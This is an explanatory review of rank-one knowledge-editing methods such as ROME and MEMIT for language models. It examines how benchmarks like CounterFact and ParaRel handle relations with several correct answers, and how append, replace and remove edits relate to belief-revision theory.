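# Editing facts that have several correct answers: one-to-many and many-to-many relations in language models

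## Facts as triples, and how a rank-one edit writes one

Knowledge editing changes a fact inside a trained language model by altering some of its weights, the numbers set during training. Facts change after a model's training data ends, and retraining a large model is slow and expensive. *Fast Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a model trained in 2019 that might still rank Theresa May above Boris Johnson when asked for the British prime minister. A good edit corrects the answer however the question is worded and leaves the answers to unrelated questions unchanged. Developers can also keep the weights as they are and supply the new fact as extra text, or merge a learned representation of it into the model's outputs. *A Comprehensive Study of Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2024) treats both alternatives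 as branches of the same field.

The standard methods and benchmarks describe a fact as one subject, one relation and one object. This works well for dates of birth but badly for siblings. The musician Prince had several, so an edit that writes the name of his sister Tyka Nelson into a model should not erase the names of the others. Whether it erases them depends on what the edit changes in the network.

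### The triple and the prompt

Researchers in model editing write a fact as a triple (s, r, o) of subject, relation and object, such as (Eiffel Tower, located in the city of, Paris). A language model takes a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and returns a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the next one. Because the model contains no list of triples, researchers test for a fact with a prompt template, a sentence that has a gap for the subject and stops where the object should come, such as "{} is located in the city of". Filling the gap with the subject gives a prompt, p(s, r). Researchers then measure P(o | p(s, r)), the probability the model gives to the object as the next words. For an object of several tokens, this is the product of each token's probability given the tokens before it.

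A template belongs to a relation and works for any subject, so a relation with several templates already has paraphrases of its question. The triple also has a direction. Changing what follows "The Space Needle is" does not change what follows "The iconic landmark in Seattle is", so changing both takes two edits.

A language model can complete a fact correctly while giving most of the probability to other tokens. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) collected 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model from 2019, completes correctly. The correct token had an average probability of 27.0%.

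### Where ROME writes

The same paper introduced Rank-One Model Editing, or ROME, the method behind most of the later experiments on facts with several answers. It depends on a particular picture of the transformer, the network design that these models share. Inside a transformer each token has a hidden vector, and layer after layer adds two things to it: an attention term, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and the output of a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which works on that token's position alone. The MLP consists of two weight matrices with a nonlinear function between them. Meng and colleagues treat the second matrix, W, as a memory. The vector that enters it is the key, the vector that comes out is the value, and a fact about a subject is a pairing of the two. (These keys and values have nothing to do with the ones inside attention.)

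To find out which layers recall the fact, they ran GPT-2 XL on the 1,000 statements and added noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens, the vectors that represent those tokens at the network's input. The average probability of the correct answer fell to 8.47%. They then restored single hidden vectors from the undisturbed run, one at a time, and measured how much of the probability returned. Apart from an expected effect just before the answer, most of the recovery came from the middle layers at the subject's last token. Restoring the layer 15 vector there raised the probability by 8.7 percentage points on average. When they restored only MLP outputs, over ten consecutive layers at a time, the recovery at that token peaked at 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs. They chose layer 18 of 48 for their edits. For GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers,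 the default is layer 5.

How much the choice of layer matters is less clear than this suggests. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) starts from earlier findings that the layer makes little difference to whether a ROME edit succeeds. In its trial on GPT-J with 100 test records, all edits at layer 5 succeeded, as did 94% of edits at layer 20. The layer mattered much more when the questions were reworded, with success falling from 99.5% at layer 5 to 73% at layer 20.

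### Key, value and update

Suppose the edit is to move the Eiffel Tower to Rome. In the triple (s, r, o), the object o is Paris, and the new object o* is Rome.

ROME first computes the key k. It runs the model on short texts that end in "Eiffel Tower" and differ only in a random prefix, then averages the vectors that enter W at the subject's last token. The key does not depend on the relation, because an autoregressive model reads from left to right and the vector at a token is unaffected by anything after it. "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of" and "The Eiffel Tower is made of" therefore produce the same key, which is why two facts about one subject can interfere with each other. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (Guo, Mao and Guo, 2026) describes the general pattern in autoregressive models as gathering attributes at the subject's position and selecting the relevant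 one later.

Next comes the value v, the output that should make the model answer "Rome". ROME finds it by search, with all weights fixed. It replaces the layer's output at the subject's last token by a trial vector z, lets the rest of the network run, and adjusts z by gradient descent for at most 20 steps to reduce

loss(z) = average over prefixes x of −log P_z(o* | x + p(s, r)) + D_KL( P_z(next token | p′) ‖ P(next token | p′) )

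Here P_z is the model with z in place and P is the original model. The first term is large when "Rome" is improbable and approaches zero as its probability approaches 1. The second is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero when they agree. The prompt p′ has the form "Eiffel Tower is a", so this term helps preserve what the model says the Eiffel Tower is while the edit changes its location. The term's weight is adjustable, and is 100 for GPT-2 XL in the 2022 paper and 0.0625 for GPT-J in a later paper from the same group. The search stops early once the loss reaches 0.05. Both terms are non-negative, so at that point "Rome" has a probability of roughly 95% or more on the editing prompt (e^−0.05 ≈ 0.951). The loss has no term for any other object that the relation might allow.

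With k and v in hand, the last step is algebra. Let the columns of a matrix K be the keys already in the memory and the columns of V their values. The assumption is that training has left W as the best least-squares fit, the matrix that makes WK as close as possible to V. ROME looks for a new matrix W′ that minimises the same error under one hard condition, W′k = v. Solving this with a Lagrange multiplier, the standard device for minimising under a constraint, gives (W′ − W)C = Lkᵀ, where C = KKᵀ, and from there

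W′ = W + L (C⁻¹k)ᵀ, with L = (v − Wk) / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

The numerator of L is the gap between the output the edit wants and the output the layer gives now, and the denominator is a single number. That the new matrix does what it should takes one line:

W′k = Wk + L (C⁻¹k)ᵀk = Wk + (v − Wk) = v

The change to W is a column vector times a row vector, so it has rank one, which gives the edit its name. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) writes the change in the same form. Training leaves no record of the keys it stored, so Meng and colleagues estimate C from 100,000 key vectors collected while the model processes Wikipedia text. They need to estimate C only up to a constant factor, because C⁻¹ appears once in the update and once in the denominator of L, so the factor cancels.

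The edit takes about two seconds on one graphics card. It can affect text well beyond the sentence it was fitted to. After an edit changed the Eiffel Tower's location to Rome, the model placed the tower across from St. Peter's Basilica.

### Many edits at once, and the rival methods

ROME writes one fact at a time. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, extended it to thousands of facts at once with a method called MEMIT. For each requested fact, MEMIT first finds a target vector for the subject's last token, much as ROME finds v. It then spreads the required change over several layers, 3 to 8 in GPT-J, starting with the lowest. The first of these six layers closes a sixth of the gap, the next a fifth of what remains, and so on until the last closes the rest. Within a layer, MEMIT solves for all facts together. If K₁ holds the new keys and R the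 gaps between wanted and present outputs, the change is R K₁ᵀ (C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹, where C₀ represents the old keys and includes a weight that sets how strongly the edit preserves their outputs. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) explains that ROME requires W′k = v exactly, while MEMIT minimizes the error on the new facts together with the error on old keys. A MEMIT batch may not contain two requests with the same subject and relation but different objects, a restriction that directly affects facts with several answers. In Meng and colleagues' example, a batch that edits Michael Jordan to play baseball cannot also have him play soccer.

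Later comparisons usually include two other editing methods, fine-tuning and MEND. Fine-tuning continues ordinary training on the new fact, often updating the weights of only one layer, until o* is probable. MEND (Mitchell et al.) trains small auxiliary networks in advance to turn the fine-tuning gradient for one example into a more targeted weight change.

Researchers are still studying rank-one editing in 2026. *CounterMoral* (2026) applies ROME to moral judgments in GPT-2 XL and Llama-2-7B. He and colleagues examine it on questions that chain two facts, and Guo and colleagues extend its key-value update to diffusion language models, which fill in masked words using the text on both sides.

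### Efficacy, paraphrase and neighborhood

Three tests have become the usual way to judge an edit from o to o*. All three use probabilities from the edited model. An edit has efficacy if, on the prompt that the editor used,

P(o* | p(s, r)) > P(o | p(s, r))

It passes the paraphrase test if the same inequality holds on a rewording q of that prompt:

P(o* | q) > P(o | q)

The neighborhood test turns the inequality round for another subject s′ of which the old object is true. The Louvre is also in Paris, and it should stay there:

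P(o | p(s′, r)) > P(o* | p(s′, r))

Each score is the share of cases in which the inequality holds, and many papers combine the three in a harmonic mean.

Meng and colleagues built the CounterFact dataset for these tests. Each of its 21,919 records has a true triple, a false object to replace the true one, and prompts for all three tests. The facts come from Wikidata and cover a few dozen relations, such as the sport an athlete plays and the city where an organization has its headquarters.

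The other common benchmark, zsRE, comes from *Zero-Shot Relation Extraction via Reading Comprehension* (Levy, Seo and colleagues, 2017), which recast extracting relations from text as answering crowd-sourced questions. In the version used for editing, each record contains a question with its true answer (for example, the year the Panzer 58 tank entered service), a rewording of the question, and one unrelated question.

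On zsRE, an edit succeeds only if the new object becomes the model's most probable continuation, which is stricter than requiring it to beat one rival. The check for side effects is weaker because it uses a randomly chosen fact, while damage is most likely in facts about subjects closely related to the edited one. GPT-2 XL got 24.2% of these unrelated facts right both before and after editing with ROME, and the fine-tuned models scored within about a point of that, so the check barely distinguishes methods that limit side effects from methods that don't.

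The CounterFact scores do separate them. In the table below, the upper rows come from the 2022 ROME paper, with one edit at a time. The lower rows come from the MEMIT paper, also from 2022, with 10,000 edits in the model at once.

| Model and editor | Edits at once | Efficacy (%) | Paraphrase (%) | Neighborhood (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, unedited | 0 | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| GPT-2 XL, fine-tuning | 1 | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
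| GPT-2 XL, MEND | 1 | 99.1 | 65.4 | 37.9 |
| GPT-2 XL, ROME | 1 | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |
| GPT-J, unedited | 0 | 15.2 | 17.7 | 83.5 |
| GPT-J, ROME | 10,000 | 50.2 | 50.4 | 50.2 |
| GPT-J, MEMIT | 10,000 | 98.9 | 88.6 | 73.7 |

In the neighborhood column, ROME's 75.4% is a small loss, because unedited GPT-2 XL prefers the right object for only 78.1% of the neighbors. Fine-tuning gets the new object accepted but also pushes it onto most of the neighbors. ROME does poorly with many edits. When applied to GPT-J one edit after another, it holds up to about 10 facts, starts to degrade at 32, and at 10,000 does no better than chance on any of the three tests.

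These inequalities compare only the probabilities of o and o*. If an edit changes Michael Jordan's sport from basketball to baseball, no test measures the effect on any other sport he played. Meng and colleagues report that after a ROME edit of GPT-2 XL, the probability of o* on the editing prompt exceeds that of o by 97.9 percentage points on average. The average probability of o* must therefore be at least 97.9%, which leaves at most about 2% for all other continuations, including any other correct answers.

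## How many objects a relation allows, and which relations the benchmarks test

Co-held answers are correct objects of the same subject and relation that an edit does not mention. An edit can damage them only if the relation allows more than one object. For example, Michael Jordan could have two sports but only one date of birth.

### Counting objects and subjects

For a subject s and a relation r, the answer set O(s, r) contains every object o for which the triple (s, r, o) is true. A relation is functional if its meaning rules out a second object, so that |O(s, r)| ≤ 1 for every subject. If a subject can have two or more objects, the relation is one-to-many. Counting in the other direction, by how many subjects can share an object, divides both groups again:

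| | An object belongs to one subject at most | An object can belong to several subjects |
|---|---|---|
| **Functional** | One-to-one: a country and its capital | Many-to-one: a person and their place of birth |
| **One-to-many** | One-to-many only: a mother and her children | Many-to-many: a person and the languages they speak |

Benchmark papers abbreviate the relation types as 1-1, N-1 and N-M, with the subject's side first. *BEAR* (2024), a paper on testing what language models know about relations, illustrates them with a country's capital (1-1), its language (N-1) and the countries it borders (N-M).

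These definitions describe how many objects a relation allows, not how many a particular subject has. The sibling relation allows several objects, and Prince had several siblings, but some people have one brother and an only child has no siblings. Adding a sister through an edit could overwrite the brother, whereas an only child has no existing sibling to overwrite. A dataset may also list fewer objects than the subject has, such as only one of Prince's siblings, because of how it was built.

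The relations for languages spoken, siblings and twin cities are many-to-many. French has many speakers, and Tyka Nelson is a sister to each of her siblings. The twin-city relation is also symmetric, so if Beirut is a twin of Lyon, Lyon is a twin of Beirut.

Head of state is harder to classify because the answer changes over time. France has had many heads of state but only one at a time, so the relation is functional once it carries a date, though there are exceptions such as Andorra, which has two co-princes. A plain triple has no date, so a database that keeps former presidents makes the relation look one-to-many, even though an edit that installs a new president should remove the old one.

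Place of birth raises a different problem. "Scranton" and "America" are both correct answers for where Joe Biden was born, but they express one fact at two levels of detail. *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models* (Elazar, Kassner and colleagues, 2021) likewise treats two different cities as contradictory birthplaces, but not a city and its country. A workable rule is to count two objects as separate answers only if neither implies the other. By this rule, French and Dutch are separate answers for the languages someone speaks, but Scranton and America are not, because birth in Scranton implies birth in America. If an edit moves someone's birthplace from Scranton to Lyon, "America" should change too, so the edit should not preserve it as a second correct answer.

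Automatic grading often accepts only one answer when several are correct. Hagström, Saynova and colleagues (2023), in *The Effect of Scaling, Retrieval Augmentation and Form on the Factual Consistency*, point out that the candidate answers for place of birth in one common benchmark include both Glasgow and Scotland, but the grading accepts only one of them for a given person. They found similar overlaps in 12 of the 30 relations they kept.

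### From LAMA to CounterFact

CounterFact, the main benchmark for rank-one edits, took its facts from earlier datasets built to test what language models know. *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2019) introduced the first of these, LAMA, a collection of fill-in-the-gap sentences. The largest part of LAMA holds 34,039 facts from Wikidata, the open database behind Wikipedia, and covers 41 relations. Two relations are one-to-one (937 facts), 23 are many-to-one (20,006 facts) and 16 are many-to-many (13,096 facts, or 38% of the total).

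LAMA tests one object at a time. When the dataset records several objects for a subject, the scoring removes the others from the candidates before ranking the tested one. A model is therefore not penalized for preferring another recorded answer, but it gets no credit for knowing all of them. BERT-large, a 340-million-parameter model from 2018, ranked the tested object first for 74.5% of one-to-one facts, 34.2% of many-to-one facts and 24.3% of many-to-many facts. Ranking words by how often they occur as objects of the relation did almost as well on many-to-many facts, scoring 22.0%.

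Petroni and colleagues also restricted LAMA to single-token objects. Generating longer answers requires extra settings, such as a correction for answer length, and they did not want these to obscure what they were measuring.

Elazar and colleagues built ParaRel from LAMA to test whether a model gives the same answer when a question is reworded. They kept 38 of LAMA's 41 relations, dropping the others as poorly defined or too mixed, and assembled 328 sentence patterns, an average of about 8.6 per relation. A consistent model names the same network after "Seinfeld originally aired on" and "Seinfeld premiered on". The test doesn't work when several answers are correct, because a model can name Albania as a neighbor of Greece under one wording and Bulgaria under another without making a mistake.

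For this reason they measured consistency only on the 31 relations that they treated as having one correct object. On the other seven, all many-to-many, they measured whether the answer stays the same, which they call determinism. BERT-large scored 52.9% on this measure, which doesn't separate real errors from switches between correct answers. They also acknowledge that this way of testing doesn't let a model return more than one answer, as an ordinary database routinely does.

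The sorting of relations into types is not entirely reliable. LAMA has 16 many-to-many relations and ParaRel has seven. ParaRel dropped only three relations in total, so at least six must have changed type between the two papers. *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024) lists 39 ParaRel relations and labels 14 of them many-to-many, including twin city, languages spoken, citizenship, occupation, employer and musical instrument. It classes record label and official language as many-to-one, although a singer can record for several labels and a country can have several official languages.

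Hagström and colleagues checked ParaRel's supposedly single-answer relations for subjects with more than one entry. They dropped the official-language relation because 280 of its 900 entries were duplicates. In other relations, they found facts with two recorded answers, such as the producer of the SNES-CD games console, listed as both Sony and Nintendo. Some duplicates were harmless, like two Audi R8 models with the same name and manufacturer. They deleted every subject–relation pair that occurred more than once, which reduced this part of ParaRel from 23,097 triples to 21,830. This makes consistency scores easier to interpret, but it also removes the facts with two recorded answers.

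Wikidata contains the objects that this narrowing left out. For the same 41 relations, *Evaluating Language Models for Knowledge Base Completion* (2023) extracted all valid objects for each subject from Wikidata, including multi-token names such as "Ball Aerospace & Technologies".

Meng and colleagues derived each CounterFact record from a ParaRel entry, reusing its triple and the hand-written templates for its relation. Some of these relations allow several objects. *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last* (2026) reproduces a record with the prompt "What is the twin city of Lyon? It is", in which the edit changes the answer from Beirut to Manila. Lyon's other twin cities include Frankfurt and Milan. The sport an athlete plays is another CounterFact relation that allows several objects, as Jordan's career shows. CounterFact also covers mother tongue, with a record that changes Thomas Joannes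 Stieltjes's from Dutch to English. This relation is a borderline case, because the 2024 list labels it many-to-one but people who grow up bilingual may have two mother tongues.

CounterFact's true objects also come from a pool of short names. For their experiments, Elazar and colleagues removed every object that was not a single token in all the models they tested, which left 26,813 triples. "Dutch" and "Beirut" are typical of the remaining objects, though a model with a different vocabulary, such as LLaMA-2, may still split some of them. "Tyka Nelson" would not have passed the filter, which probably helps explain why the 2024 list of ParaRel relations contains no siblings, children or spouses, even though family relations are among the clearest examples of questions with several answers.

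### How often the datasets repeat a subject and relation

In *SetKE*, Wei, Yu and colleagues (2025) counted how often triples in the editing datasets overlap. One of these datasets is MQuAKE, a benchmark of questions that chain several facts together. It has a counterfactual version (CF) and a version based on changes over time (T).

| Dataset | Triples examined | Same subject and relation as another triple | Same relation and object as another triple |
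|---|---|---|---|
| zsRE | 10,000 | 0 | 902 |
| ParaRel | 27,738 | 2,242 | 23,241 |
| CounterFact | 10,000 | 315 | 9,376 |
| MQuAKE-CF | 9,218 | 28 | 3,970 |
| MQuAKE-T | 1,868 | 0 | 3 |

Wei and colleagues call overlap pervasive, and by their definition only 5.92% of the CounterFact triples are free of it. But nearly all of that overlap comes from different subjects that share an object, such as two people whose native language is French. Those two facts have different prompts, so editing one does not involve the other's prompt. Wei and colleagues recognize this and concentrate on triples that share a subject and a relation, which make up 3.2% of the CounterFact sample and 8.1% of ParaRel. Their example is the Roman Empire, which lay in both Europe and Asia. The 2024 list labels continent a many-to-one relation, which fits most subjects but not all of them.

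The 3.2% is based only on triples recorded in the dataset, so a city with ten twin cities isn't counted if the dataset records only one of them. The true share of CounterFact edits with co-held answers could therefore be much higher, and finding it would require looking up all the correct answers for every record. Similarly, the zero for zsRE means that no two of its records ask for different objects of the same subject and relation, but each question may have more than one correct answer.

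Most subjects in CounterFact appear in only one record. The data page for *Related Knowledge Perturbation Matters* (2025) lists 21,919 CounterFact records for 20,391 subjects, an average of 1.1 each and never more than four. There are 1,528 more records than subjects, so at least 92% of the subjects appear exactly once. To study how edits to the same subject disturb each other, the researchers had to build a new dataset, S2RKE, with between 3 and 13 records per subject and an average of 4.9.

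### Other subjects, but not other objects

CounterFact tests for side effects with 82,650 neighborhood prompts, according to *Assessing Knowledge Editing in Language Models via Relation Perspective* (Wei, Yu and colleagues, 2023). For the edit that replaces Beirut with Manila as Lyon's twin city, these prompts are about other cities twinned with Beirut. The ones reproduced in *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last* are about Los Angeles, Athens and Beijing, and the model passes if it still assigns Beirut a higher probability than Manila.

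None of these prompts tests whether the model can still name Frankfurt or Milan as twins of Lyon. The neighborhood test samples from the subjects that share the old object, while co-held answers are the remaining members of O(s, r) for the edited subject. This omission doesn't matter for a functional relation, which has no remaining members, but in a one-to-many relation a method could pass every CounterFact test after destroying all the co-held answers.

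Meng and colleagues chose neighbors close to the edited subject because an edit is most likely to spill over to them. The same reasoning makes an even stronger case for testing the subject's other correct answers, since a question about Lyon's other twin cities uses practically the same key as the edit.

The neighborhood test can also give wrong results when the relation is many-to-many. Manila is a false answer for Lyon, but the design does not guarantee that it is false for every neighbor. If a neighboring city is twinned with both Beirut and Manila, a model that prefers Manila for that city fails the test even though its answer is correct.

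The test of whether the edit worked has a related problem, because it requires Manila to become more probable than Beirut. This requirement makes sense for the Eiffel Tower, which cannot be in both Rome and Paris, but Lyon can gain Manila as a twin city and keep Beirut. The 2023 paper makes the assumption of replacement explicit by describing the Lyon edit as deleting Beirut and adding Manila, though the prompt contains no instruction to delete Beirut. Some of the further prompts in the record, such as "Lyon's twin city is known for", also presuppose that Lyon has only one twin.

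### Why researchers prefer questions with one answer

Single-answer questions have the practical advantage that a program can grade them without ambiguity. Elazar and colleagues asked BERT-large in three wordings which country borders Albania, and it answered Greece, Turkey and Kosovo. Greece and Kosovo are correct, but neither was the object on record, so exact matching would mark all three answers wrong. Accepting more answers solves the problem only if the list is complete, and lists of twin cities or languages spoken may well be incomplete. With a functional relation, any answer that contradicts the recorded object is an error. The grader still has to handle alternative names and levels of detail, but not a second correct object missing from the record.

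This matters most when researchers compare a model before and after a change. In *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four open models with 2 to 31 billion parameters on false facts and counted how many other answers went from correct to incorrect. Asked for a person's child, a model that named one daughter before the update and another afterwards would seem to have lost a fact. They therefore kept only subject–relation pairs with a unique or clearly primary object, and excluded relations such as HasChild.

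They also narrowed some relations to allow only one answer. A game may have several developers, for example, but their relation DevelopedByPrimary asks only for the main one. These restrictions still left 432,562 verified triples across 39 relations, which is plenty of data for studying how far damage spreads from one fact to others. However, the method cannot measure damage within an answer set. If one of their fine-tuned models lost the names of two of a woman's three children, the error count would not change.

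## Adding, replacing and removing: what an edit can ask for

Every edit in CounterFact replaces one object with another. When a relation allows several answers, someone might instead want to add an answer or remove a wrong one while keeping the rest.

O is the answer set before the edit, o is one of its members, and o* is a new object. The table shows four possible goals of an edit, using the continents of the Roman Empire as an example, with O = {Europe, Asia}. The sign ∪ joins two sets, and O \ {o} means O without o.

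| Request | What the requester must name | Answer set afterwards | Roman Empire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Append | o* | O ∪ {o*} | Add Africa: {Europe, Asia, Africa} |
| Replace | o and o* | (O \ {o}) ∪ {o*} | Africa for Europe: {Asia, Africa} |
| Remove | o | O \ {o} | Drop Europe: {Asia} |
| Set replacement | Every member of O* | O* | Africa alone: {Africa} |

The example comes from *SetKE*, in which Wei and colleagues change Europe to Africa and keep Asia. The real empire also held North Africa, so only appending Africa produces a true list.

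A replace is a remove followed by an append. A set replacement removes every old answer not in O* and appends every new one. If O has a single member, a replace and a set replacement with one new object give the same result, so researchers who work on functional relations don't need to distinguish them.

### What a triple leaves open

An edit request is usually a triple such as (Roman Empire, continent, Africa). This adds Africa but doesn't specify whether the old answers, Europe and Asia, should stay. Four results therefore fit the request: {Europe, Asia, Africa}, {Europe, Africa}, {Asia, Africa} and {Africa}. With n old answers there are 2ⁿ possible results, or 1,024 for a city with ten twin cities. A triple is a complete instruction for a functional relation such as date of birth, because only one answer is allowed and the new one must replace the old.

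CounterFact narrows the choice by also specifying an old object. If that object is Europe, the intended set of answers is either {Asia, Africa} or {Africa}. But ROME's loss doesn't use the old object, so for a given prompt ROME computes the same weight change whether the user wants to add Africa, replace Europe with it, or make it the only answer.

In *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024) make the more general complaint that most editing algorithms receive only an input and an output, such as "The Space Needle is in" and "London", with no source or surrounding conversation. People use such context to interpret what someone tells them, and many facts are too complicated to state unambiguously without it.

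### Four notations for an edit

Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, distinguish modification from injection. A modification changes a fact the model already encodes, from (s, r, o) to (s, r, o*). An injection adds a fact the model lacks. For a functional relation, an injection fills an empty set. For a one-to-many relation such as sibling or occupation, it appends o* to the existing set, changing {o₁, …, oₙ} to {o₁, …, oₙ, o*}.

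This distinction depends on what the model knew before the edit, while the four requests in the table depend on what the requester wants. An injection can therefore also be a request to replace an answer. For example, if a model knows only that the Roman Empire lay in Europe and Asia, the fact about Africa is new to it, so the edit is an injection. But a requester who believes that Europe is a mistake may want Africa to replace it.

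For their benchmark, RippleEdits, Cohen and colleagues collected 2,000 facts added to or changed in Wikidata in the 250 days after July 2022, to use as injections for models trained earlier. Another 2,000 edits are modifications, which replace a true object with a false one of the same type. One replaces Melinda Gates with Ricciarda Cybo Malaspina as Bill Gates's spouse. For one-to-many relations, they also adopt a rule called Preservation, that adding an object should not affect the others.

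In their 2023 paper on editing relations, Wei and colleagues write the edit of Lyon's twin city as two objectives on one prompt q. The delete objective minimizes P(Beirut | q), and the add objective maximizes P(Manila | q). These objectives can't be treated as a separate remove and append, because the probabilities of different answers to one prompt sum to at most 1. Raising P(Manila | q) to 1 would therefore reduce Beirut's probability to 0, along with Frankfurt's and Milan's. The delete objective doesn't specify which answers should receive the probability that Beirut loses.

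The same paper gets around this with relation-based edits, which put both cities in the prompt and leave the model to supply the relation, as in "The relation between Lyon and Manila is". Lyon and Beirut have a separate prompt, so a model could answer "twin city" to both. But such edits hardly carry over to the ordinary prompt. When ROME edited GPT-J through relation prompts, it succeeded on those prompts every time, but the new object was more probable than the old one on the ordinary prompt in only 31% of cases. Editing the ordinary prompt directly raised that to 99.99%.

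*SetKE* uses the most general notation, (s, r, O) → (s, r, O*), because the usual one does not distinguish a change to one object from a change to the whole set. It can express all four requests through the choice of O*. However, the requester has to list every object that should be correct after the edit, because any object left out is deleted. The list {Africa, Asia} removes Europe even if its author just copied an incomplete database entry.

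Removal has its own difficulty when the relation is functional. Hase and colleagues ask where the British prime minister would live if not at 10 Downing Street. There are many possibilities and little reason to prefer one, so it is unclear what the edited model should answer. A one-to-many relation often avoids this problem because other correct answers remain. For example, removing Europe from the Roman Empire's continents still leaves Asia.

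### Why a new object should leave the others alone

The rule that Cohen and colleagues adopt seems obvious, but the argument for it depends on three premises:

1. The relation is not functional, so a subject can have both o and o*.
2. The new fact therefore contradicts none of the old facts in O.
3. A rational change of belief gives up an old belief only when consistency requires it.

If all three hold, the old answers should stay, and {Europe, Asia} should become {Europe, Asia, Africa}.

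The third premise comes from belief revision theory, the study of how a rational agent should change its beliefs. Its dominant model goes back to Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson (1985), in *On the logic of theory change*, and goes by their initials, AGM. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) explains, the model represents an agent's beliefs as a set of sentences K that includes everything that follows logically from it. Expansion adds a sentence p and removes nothing:

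K + p = Cn(K ∪ {p})

Here Cn stands for all the logical consequences of a set. Revision also adds p, but first removes whatever it must to keep the result consistent:

K * p = (K ÷ ¬p) + p

The term K ÷ ¬p is a contraction, which removes "not p" from K while removing as little else as possible. If K does not contain "not p", the contraction changes nothing, so revision is the same as expansion.

Someone who believes that the Roman Empire lay in Europe and in Asia can accept that it also lay in Africa and keep both old beliefs, so this revision is a plain expansion. But someone who believes that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, and that a building stands in only one city, must give up one of those beliefs to accept that the tower is in Rome. The usual advice is to give up the one with less explanatory power, which here is the single fact about Paris.

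The step from the first premise to the second is weak, because a relation may allow many objects in general while the agent believes that the list for this subject is complete. Suppose the agent's basic beliefs are that the Roman Empire lay in Europe, in Asia and on no other continent. The last belief contradicts p on its own, so the agent has to give it up but can keep the other two.

Suppose instead that the last belief is that the empire lay on exactly two continents. No single belief now contradicts p, but the three together do, and dropping any one of them restores consistency. Dropping the count makes the edit an append, while dropping the belief about Europe makes it a replace and keeps the count. Logic alone doesn't determine which to drop. (A functional relation is the special case where the count is one and comes from the meaning of the relation, which makes it hard to give up.)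 This problem can arise in practice with siblings, because a biography may say how many there were. The argument for leaving old answers alone therefore also requires that the agent has no such count, or trusts it less than the named answers.

When p contradicts an agent's beliefs, the AGM postulates permit the agent to discard every previous belief that does not follow from p. Logicians have proposed extra conditions that require beliefs unrelated to p to survive, but these do not help with the continents, because the number of continents is clearly related to which ones there are.

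A second limitation is that AGM deals only with full belief. Hase and colleagues prefer a Bayesian standard, in which beliefs come in degrees and a new object can be evidence about an old one without contradicting it. For example, learning that someone speaks Icelandic might reasonably lower the probability of a weak guess that they also speak Portuguese. The argument still holds for answers the model is sure of, but an edit need not preserve every probability exactly.

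Hase and colleagues also doubt that a language model has a single set of beliefs to revise, since it may express the beliefs of different people in different contexts. They don't see why a small amount of fine-tuning should trigger rational revision either. So the argument provides a standard for the edited model's answers, but no reason to expect a rank-one edit to meet it.

### Counterfactuals and singular questions

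CounterFact's edits are false on purpose, and the author of a counterfactual can stipulate anything, including that Manila replaces Beirut. This is a reasonable way to read a record that names both cities, but it justifies removing only Beirut, not Frankfurt or Milan, which aren't in the request.

A counterfactual edit can also add an answer without replacing the existing ones. The running example in RippleEdits adds a false sibling for Prince, Nicholas Carminowe, and the edited model should still name Tyka Nelson as his sister.

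Counterfactual edits raise a harder question about which other facts should remain true. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *EVEDIT*, call the facts that an editor holds fixed the deduction anchor. If an edit moves the Eiffel Tower to Tokyo, "Tokyo is in Japan" and "the Eiffel Tower is in France" are each compatible with it, but not both together. They prove that, when an edit contradicts some but not all of a model's knowledge, consistency fails if the anchor is empty or if it contains everything that doesn't directly conflict with the edit. Multiple correct answers to the same question don't normally cause this problem. For example, Frankfurt and Milan can both remain twin cities of Lyon whether or not Manila is one too.

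The proposed remedy is to describe an event along with the fact, which would also make clear what kind of edit someone wants. For example, "Lyon signed a twinning agreement with Manila" describes an addition, while "Lyon ended its agreement with Beirut and signed one with Manila" describes a replacement.

The singular wording of "What is the twin city of Lyon?" is weak evidence that teaching a model to answer "Manila" also teaches it that Lyon has no other twin. Every subject gets the same template, so the singular carries no information about Lyon in particular. The model also answered "Beirut" to the same question before the edit, when Frankfurt and Milan were twins too. If that answer didn't exclude them, the new one shouldn't either.

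The objection does matter for testing. If a model answers "Manila" to a singular question after an append, its answer is correct, since such a question requires only one answer. Showing that the model has lost Frankfurt requires a question that allows it to name both cities.

Formal definitions can contain the same assumption implicitly. Liu and colleagues count a fact as known if the model gives its answer a probability of at least 1 − ε, with ε below 0.5. At most one answer to a given prompt can reach that threshold, so if a model split its probability evenly between Europe and Asia, neither fact would count as known. Their framework allows several prompts per fact, and asking a separate yes-or-no question about each continent would avoid the problem.

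### Answers that are true for a time

Some relations, such as head of state, are functional only at a given time. When Joe Biden became president of the United States, updating the answer to "Who is the president?" meant replacing Donald Trump with Biden, while updating the answer to "Who has been president?" meant appending Biden to a list that already included Trump.

Yin, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *History Matters*, attach a start and an end date to each triple. They also separate two reasons for editing, which a plain triple doesn't distinguish. A correction repairs something that was never true, so the old object should be removed entirely. If the world has changed, the edit is an update, and the old object should remain as history.

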